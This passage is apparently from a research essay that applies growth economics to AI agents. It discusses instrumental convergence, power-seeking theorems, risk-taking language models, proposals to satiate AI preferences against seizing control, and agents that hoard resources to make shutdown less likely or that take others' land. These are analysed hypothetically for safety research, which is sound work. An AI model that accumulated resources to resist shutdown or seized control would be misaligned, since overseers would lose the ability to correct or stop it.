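*BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents keep to budgets, contains a supply-chain simulation with a reward at every step. The reward includes operating profit but leaves out spending on manufacturing and shipping, which pays off only four to six steps later. The stated reason is that including these costs would make the problem almost short-sighted. But an agent that maximises the undiscounted total would still have reason to look ahead if they were included, because the later revenue would still count. Leaving them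 out changes the goal by giving the agent less reason to limit production, although the cost of holding stock and the penalties for overstocking and running out of cash still discourage overproduction.

### When running out of resources ends the episode

In a model with a constant risk of shutdown, an agent's resources don't affect its chance of survival. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study the opposite case in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agent's budget rises and falls with its rewards, and the episode ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent tries to maximise total reward, which equals the final budget minus the initial one. It therefore has a terminal-stock objective, but receives the reward for it at each step.

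The threat of ruin affects an agent's choices in two opposite ways. An agent with little money and many steps left has a lot of future reward to protect, so it chooses safe actions even if they earn less on average. With few steps left, it has little to protect and can't lose more than it has, so it may prefer a gamble that is bad on average. If its budget is large enough, neither effect matters, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

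In one example, an agent chooses each round between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chances. An agent with $1 and three rounds left does slightly better to start with gold, because it has only $1 to lose. Its expected final wealth is $6.88, against $6.50 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds left, silver is the better start.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models. All five chose silver with ten rounds left. With three rounds left, the three models trained to reason chose gold and the other two chose silver. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models switched to silver. The researchers present these as qualitative examples because they ran only a few prompts. Still, the results suggest that a model needs to work through the problem before its choices follow the incentives the theory describes.

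The gamble can also harm whoever deploys the agent. If the gamble loses $10 and a company's agent has only $1 in its account, the agent loses $1 but the company may still owe the other $9. Penalising the bad outcome more heavily has no effect, because the agent never loses more than it holds. In the theory, the remedy is to raise the reward for an action that can't lead to the bad outcome.

### No direct test of reward timing

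None of these experiments measures how an agent's accumulation changes when the timing of the reward varies but the task stays the same. None compares an agent rewarded for consumption with one rewarded for its final stock. The experiments on money choices test models that developers had already trained for other purposes. The business simulations give every agent a goal based on final value or profit, and the survival study varies the number of rounds and the budget.

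The nearest comparison is in *ProCredit*, although it measures success at tasks. Ma and colleagues trained two sets of agents with the same total score for any given attempt. One method gave every turn the same credit, and the other gave more to turns that made progress. The totals were equal, so the best possible behaviour was the same under both methods, but agents trained with the second completed more of the test tasks: 72% against 65% for the smallest model, 78% against 75% for the middle one and 79% against 76% for the largest. The timing of credit can therefore change what an agent learns even when the best plan stays the same.

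## Whether continuously rewarded AI agents would take fewer resources

An agent whose goal is to cure a disease and an agent whose goal is to make paperclips both need electricity, equipment and time. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea well known in papers from 2008 and 2012.

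In the growth models, capital is useful to every planner. A planner who values only the final stock builds towards the highest level that saving all output could sustain, while an impatient planner who values consumption along the way may run its stock down. It therefore helps to ask separately whether an agent accumulates, how fast it accumulates and where it stops.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) mention turnpike theory in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as an earlier study of how certain paths of accumulation tend to be best, but they don't use its results. Applying the golden rule to AI agents is an extrapolation from economics, and so are the calculations below, except those attributed to a named work.

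### How much convergence theorists have proved

Turner and colleagues give each state of an environment a reward and ask which choices are best under most ways of distributing the rewards. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or enter a hallway that leads to two rooms and then stay in one of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four places. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, almost all that matters is where the agent ends up. Shutdown is then best only if its reward is higher than those of both rooms, which happens in 8 of the 24 cases. At γ = 0, the agent compares shutdown only with the hallway, and each is better in 12 cases, so the tendency to avoid shutdown in this example comes entirely from the agent's patience.

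Some of Turner and colleagues' theorems hold at every γ, but they require a strict symmetry. The agent's options after one action must include a relabelled copy of all its options after the other, with the same timing. The hallway breaks that symmetry. The theorems that apply to more environments cover agents that maximise long-run average reward (γ = 1). Such agents tend to avoid ending up in any one state they can't leave, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

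The golden rule is a reason for caution about that conjecture. An agent that maximises the long-run average utility of consumption is as patient as an agent can be, yet it stops at 17.2 units in an economy that could hold 89.4. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern most ways of assigning rewards, not this particular one. But an agent can be patient and have good reason to avoid shutdown without wanting all the resources it could get.

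Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time and allows any ranking of final outcomes. Here, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if we know nothing about an agent's goals except that it has some, it is more likely to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does plus something extra. If the extra power extends in every direction, as more money might, the agent chooses that option with probability 1.

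Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney also proves that no ranking of options by power can predict every such choice. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. Which option gives the agent more power depends on how many of the outcomes it would be happy with. If it is happy with all but one, it prefers the first option, which guarantees success, over the second, which succeeds about 92% of the time. If it is happy with only one, it prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%.

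Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim has some truth, but may be of little use for predicting what happens in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the power to bring about almost any outcome is attractive to an agent with almost any goal.

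Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. Thorstad argues that an agent might not pursue resources even if they would help it, and that an agent that does pursue them might not go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught.

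Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems:

- They mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which is dangerous only if the agent is already pursuing something harmful.
- Counting states can give absurd results. Suppose a developer replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in various ways. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to go there.
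- Training does not pick an agent's values at random. Most rearrangements of a kind person's values would favour harming strangers, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have turned out that way.

The last objection is the most damaging, because it applies to any argument based on what most possible goals would favour. But it doesn't show that trained agents will be restrained, and Thorstad's direct evidence that they will be is thin. It includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, declined to give everyone tumours for research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real resources over a long period.

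### The case for restraint

An agent rewarded for consumption gives up reward today for every unit it invests. When some factor of production is fixed, it therefore stops accumulating capital at the golden-rule level, or below it if it discounts future reward. It would stop there even if it cared about no one else, because more capital would make it worse off by its own standard.

Utility that levels off is a stronger restraint, because it works even without a fixed factor. Suppose an agent gains nothing from consuming more than 1 unit a year. At a return of 5% it needs 20 units of capital, however much more the economy could produce. In the running example it needs only 1.2 units, about 7% of the golden-rule stock.

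Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes using this deliberately. An AI might, for instance, care mainly about getting a high score on each task. Developers could give it the high score whenever they have not caught it undermining their control, and reserve a small bonus for good work. Suppose this gives the AI 99% of what it could ever get, and it is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise. Trying to seize control is then worthwhile for the AI only if the chance of success is above about 89%.

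Redwood Research does not expect this to restrain an AI far more powerful than humanity, which could be almost certain of success. Finding out what an AI wants is another obstacle. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity as its payment.

Risk aversion could also help. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed AIs for which each additional unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Suppose such an agent holds 100 units and could stake them all for a chance to win 10,000. With linear utility, it accepts if the chance of winning is above 1%. If utility is the square root of resources, the chance must be above 10%. If utility levels off so that 100 units give half of the highest possible utility, the chance must be above 50%.

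These thresholds apply to gambles. When the outcome is certain, a terminal-stock agent saves everything, however curved its utility function is. Making it risk-averse could therefore discourage a dangerous bid for power without weakening its incentive to accumulate resources safely.

### The case against

The fixed factor may disappear. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes how full automation would let labour, capital and ideas all grow along with the economy, so growth would speed up. Other bottlenecks could still prevent this, as Epoch AI acknowledges. But even if a fixed factor remains, the golden-rule stock may be enormous. Suppose an agent starts where the return after depreciation is 10%, depreciation is 5%, and output is proportional to k^α. The table shows how many times its starting stock it would eventually hold:

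| Exponent α | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 2% | No discounting | Save-everything ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 13 | 39 | 128 |
| 0.95 | 3,300 | 4.2 million | 3.5 billion | 9.7 billion |

In the bottom row, an agent with a 5% discount rate holds far less than the save-everything ceiling, but its stock is still thousands of times larger than at the start. People who share a planet with that agent would not be much reassured that it could have accumulated more.

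Utility may also be close to linear. An agent that earns one point for every paperclip has a flow-utility objective, because it is rewarded at every step and uses up metal to earn its reward. But the thousandth paperclip is worth as much to it as the first, so its curvature θ is zero. With a linear technology and a long horizon, it would spend most of its time building factories and make its paperclips near the end. If an agent is instead rewarded for holding resources or for gains in wealth, rewarding it continuously need not make it take fewer resources.

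Even the argument from satiation has a gap. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an article from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, points out that an agent with one limited want and one unlimited want still has unlimited wants overall. People want only so much oxygen, but they could go on improving the world for a very long time.

The strength of the unlimited want hardly matters. If an agent has 1,000 units of capital and needs 20 to satisfy its limited wants, the other 980 are useful only for its unlimited want, however weak that want is. Redwood Research accepts a version of this objection. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and 10% is ambitious, then once the 90% is satisfied, the ambitious 10% determines what the AI does, although the AI still has more to lose from being caught than a wholly ambitious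 one would.

### Rivals that save

Even if some agents prefer to consume, they may end up owning very little. If two economies start at equal size and each earns a continuously compounded return of 80% a year, but one reinvests all its output and the other only half, the first will be 2.2 times as large as the second after two years and 55 times as large after ten. In Forethought's interview *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder discusses why this kind of competition makes restraint on growth unstable.

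Economists have a similar result for people who share one economy. Borissov and Pakhnin (2016), in *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources*, prove that if people own natural resources privately and differ in patience, the most patient determine the long-run growth rate. They model publicly owned resources separately.

This argument predicts who will own most of the resources, but it does not show that any particular agent would change its behaviour. Companies own the capital that today's AI agents manage, so selection would act mainly on companies. A company whose agents reinvest more would outgrow its competitors whether or not the agents want resources for themselves.

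The size of the saver's lead also depends on technology. In the running example, where each economy has its own fixed factor, the saver ends with 5.2 times the capital of a rival at the golden rule but only 1.7 times the output. The saver needs all of that output to replace worn-out capital, so it would have to let its capital shrink to divert any output to defence in an emergency. The rival could divert the 1.72 units a year it has to spare.

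With a linear technology, a society that wants to consume without steadily losing influence could divide its capital at the start. Suppose it puts half into a fund that reinvests everything and lives on the returns from the other half. At an annual return of 80%, it could consume 0.4 units a year for each unit of starting capital, as much as a society that reinvests half its output could consume at first. A rival that starts with the same capital and saves everything would never be more than twice as large. But consumption would stay at 0.4, while in the society that reinvests half its output it would grow by 40% a year. People who care mostly about the near future would then give up some influence once, instead of losing more every year.

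### Reserves against shutdown

A constant risk of shutdown has the same effect as impatience and so reduces accumulation. That changes if resources make a shutdown less likely, for instance because the agent can pay for backup computers or legal help. Let h(k) be the yearly risk when the agent holds k, and V the total utility it can expect if it keeps operating. An agent with no impatience then settles where

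f′(k) = δ + h(k) + h′(k) × V/u′(c).

If more capital lowers the risk, h′(k) is negative and the last term acts like an extra return on capital. The next table applies this to the running example. Utility is twice the square root of consumption, utility after a shutdown is zero, and in every row the risk is 5% a year at a capital stock of 6.1.

| Effect of doubling the stock on the yearly risk of shutdown | Stock at which the agent settles |
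|---|---|
| Raises it by 7% | 2.0 |
| None | 6.1 |
| Lowers it by 7% | 11.1 |
| Lowers it by 16% | 20.3 |
| Lowers it by 29% | 37 |
| Lowers it by 50% | 58 |

If doubling its stock lowers the risk by just 16%, an agent that values only consumption holds more than the golden-rule stock of 17.2. It accepts lower consumption each year for a better chance of consuming for more years.

But reserves held for safety do not have to grow forever. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll, 2023) studies models in which households save as a precaution and have a target level of wealth. Every stock in the table is also below the save-everything ceiling.

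Developers might discourage hoarding by being more likely to shut down agents that hoard, which would make holding resources dangerous for the agent. In the top row, even a weak link between hoarding and shutdown cuts the stock from 6.1 to 2.0. But this works only while the agent can't use its resources to prevent shutdown. An agent that expected to become too strong to shut down might accept a higher risk for a while to reach that point.

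### Chains of short-lived agents

Developers could try to prevent long-term accumulation by running each agent for only a day. But whoever deploys the agents usually has a longer horizon and may start a new copy every morning with whatever the last one left.

Suppose an economy's capital k wears out completely each period and its output is k^(1/3). If each agent lives for one period and passes on a third of its output, every agent in the chain can consume 0.385. If the first agent instead consumes everything, it gets 0.577 and its successors get nothing, so average consumption over a chain of 100 agents is only 0.006.

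What the agents learn therefore depends on how the developer compares them. If every training episode starts from the same stock, an agent gets no reward for leaving anything behind, and training favours agents that consume everything. If the stock carries over and the developer keeps the type of agent with the best average over a whole chain, training favours saving a third, the share that maintains the golden rule. Agents with one-period lives would then accumulate as if they had an unlimited horizon, though a single agent that cared only about its own reward could still gain by saving less.

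A short life restrains agents even less when they are rewarded for gains in wealth. With one good, investing everything maximizes both today's gain and wealth a century from now. At a return of 5%, a hundred such agents running one after another for a year each turn 1 unit into 148, the same amount a single terminal-stock planner would reach.

With several goods, the chain can fail. In the economy with fixed recipes, suppose an agent inherits 100 units of each good and its reward is the amount of good 1 it leaves. It makes 250 units of good 1 and none of good 2. Its successor can't produce anything, because both recipes need both goods. But if the agent's reward is the total value of the goods it leaves, at the von Neumann prices of 4 and 3, 250 units of good 1 are worth 1,000 and 200 units of each good are worth 1,400. The agent then makes 200 of each, and the chain stays on the path of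 fastest growth even though no agent looks more than one period ahead.

### Taking what others own

All the turnpike theorems described so far assume a planner who owns the whole economy, so they show how much capital is worth having but don't cover taking it from someone else. A flow-utility agent that has 8 units and wants 17.2 must give up 9.2 units of consumption to build the rest. If it could seize those 9.2 units while giving up little consumption, it would have reason to, even though its target is modest.

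Land, the fixed factor, makes this worse. At the golden rule, more capital would lower the agent's consumption, but more land would raise it. If output doubles whenever capital and land both double, an agent with twice the land could hold twice the capital, 34.4 units, and consume 3.44 a year instead of 1.72. Holding 34.4 units on its original land would allow only 1.53. So an agent that has stopped adding capital may still want its neighbours' land, and the more strongly the fixed factor limits growth, the more that land is worth to it.

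It is also an open question in the work on convergence whether seeking power means taking it from others. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends ordering pizza would each accept anyone else's choice, every one of them has complete power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's.

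Economists study such conflicts using models with more than one decision-maker. In *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) analyse two countries that each divide their resources between consumption, productive investment and arms. In Grossman and Mendoza's *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition* (2002), consumption improves people's chances of survival, and does so more when resources are scarce, so scarcity leads people to put more time and effort into competing for resources.

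Grossman and Mendoza also find that expecting abundance later increases this effort now, because survival becomes more valuable. If the same holds for AI agents, an agent that values future consumption and expects rapid growth might compete hardest for resources before the growth begins.
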